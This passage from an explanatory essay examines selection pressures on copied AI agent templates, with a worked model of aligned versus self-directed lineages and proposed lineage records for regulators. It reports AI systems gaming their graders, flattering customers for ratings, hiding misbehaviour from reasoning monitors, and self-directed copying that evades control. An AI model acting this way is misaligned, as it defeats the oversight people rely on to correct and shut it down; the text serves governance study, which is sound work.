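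Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective measures, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgement. The parcel firm could do this by copying the template that gets the most missing parcels to customers, whatever rating the customers give it. This would remove the reward for charming people, but Harris acknowledges that AIs could still exploit flaws in an automatic measure. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a capability evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

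### Whether customers can reward good behaviour

Lo and Zhao ask when selection would favour AIs that help people. In their model, an aligned instance reproduces more slowly than a self-directed one, because it spends some of its resources on serving people while the self-directed one uses everything to copy itself. If the benefits of that service go to society in general, they give the aligned lineage no advantage, because its competitors also gain from a prosperous human population.

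The aligned lineage can still end up larger when AIs fail together, because instances that share weights or infrastructure can all stop at once and people may choose which to restore. Suppose two lineages start at equal size, and the self-directed one doubles every generation while the aligned one grows by a factor of 1.8. After ten generations, a failure stops both. If people restore 60% of the aligned lineage and 10% of the self-directed one, the aligned lineage ends up about twice as large. If they still restore 60% of the aligned lineage but mistakenly restore more than about 21% of the self-directed one, the self-directed lineage remains larger.

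The retirement of a base model is a familiar failure of this kind, because people choose which templates to move to a new model. Their choice would favour helpfulness if they moved the agents that solved customers' problems, but it might favour flattery if they moved the ones with the best ratings.

Lo and Zhao find that selection favours zero alignment if people are too bad at telling the two kinds of AI apart, or if AIs can restore themselves well enough without help. People may also stop making the effort to tell them apart. A shop that carefully audits its agent bears the cost, while other shops benefit when sellers improve their products in response. Each shop is tempted to leave the auditing to the others, and if most of them do, sellers lose the incentive to improve.

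In the model, a weak penalty leaves self-directed behaviour worthwhile, but a very strong one can make appearing aligned or evading control more profitable than complying. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which developers penalised AI models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the AI models kept misbehaving but learned to hide it. The model also implies that alignment achieved through restrictions can erode once those restrictions end, unless customers or developers keep rewarding it.

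### What lineage records would measure

These arguments depend on facts that somebody could record, such as who copies a template and how closely the copy resembles it. Rana and Singh consider the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but hard to apply in governance without measurable thresholds. They want regulators to ask of each system, "Can this system become a lineage?"

The proposed lineage records would require developers of high-impact agents to track prompts, memories, tools, adapters, merged models, deployment settings and reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Before release, a system would have to meet fixed requirements, including that it could not acquire cloud computing on its own or deploy itself without supervision, that developers could revoke each variant, and that tests had confirmed people could still shut it down in unfamiliar conditions.

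Suppose a year's records list 300 new templates, half from a single parent and the rest equally from 50 others. The effective number of parents is about four, which could not be calculated from sales figures. The dates in the records would give the length of a generation, and the number of children per template would give each template's fitness.

Measuring heredity would also require behavioural tests. An auditor could give the same set of parcel queries to each new template, its parent, and other templates on the same base model. If the new templates didn't resemble their parents more than they resembled the others, selection among the parents would have little effect on how later templates behaved, however many copies were on record. If they did, the auditor could check whether the templates with the most children were also the most honest, the cheapest or the highest rated.

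Even complete records would not explain why developers copied a template many times. They may have copied it because it worked well or because its maker was famous, and only randomised trials like those described above could separate the two reasons. If the duty applied only to developers of high-impact systems, the records would also miss hobbyists and small firms, who are among the many selectors that worry Müller and his co-authors.

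It would also be useful to record the name of the person who approved each copy. If a growing share of new templates had no human approver, regulators would have measurable evidence that people were losing control of the copying.
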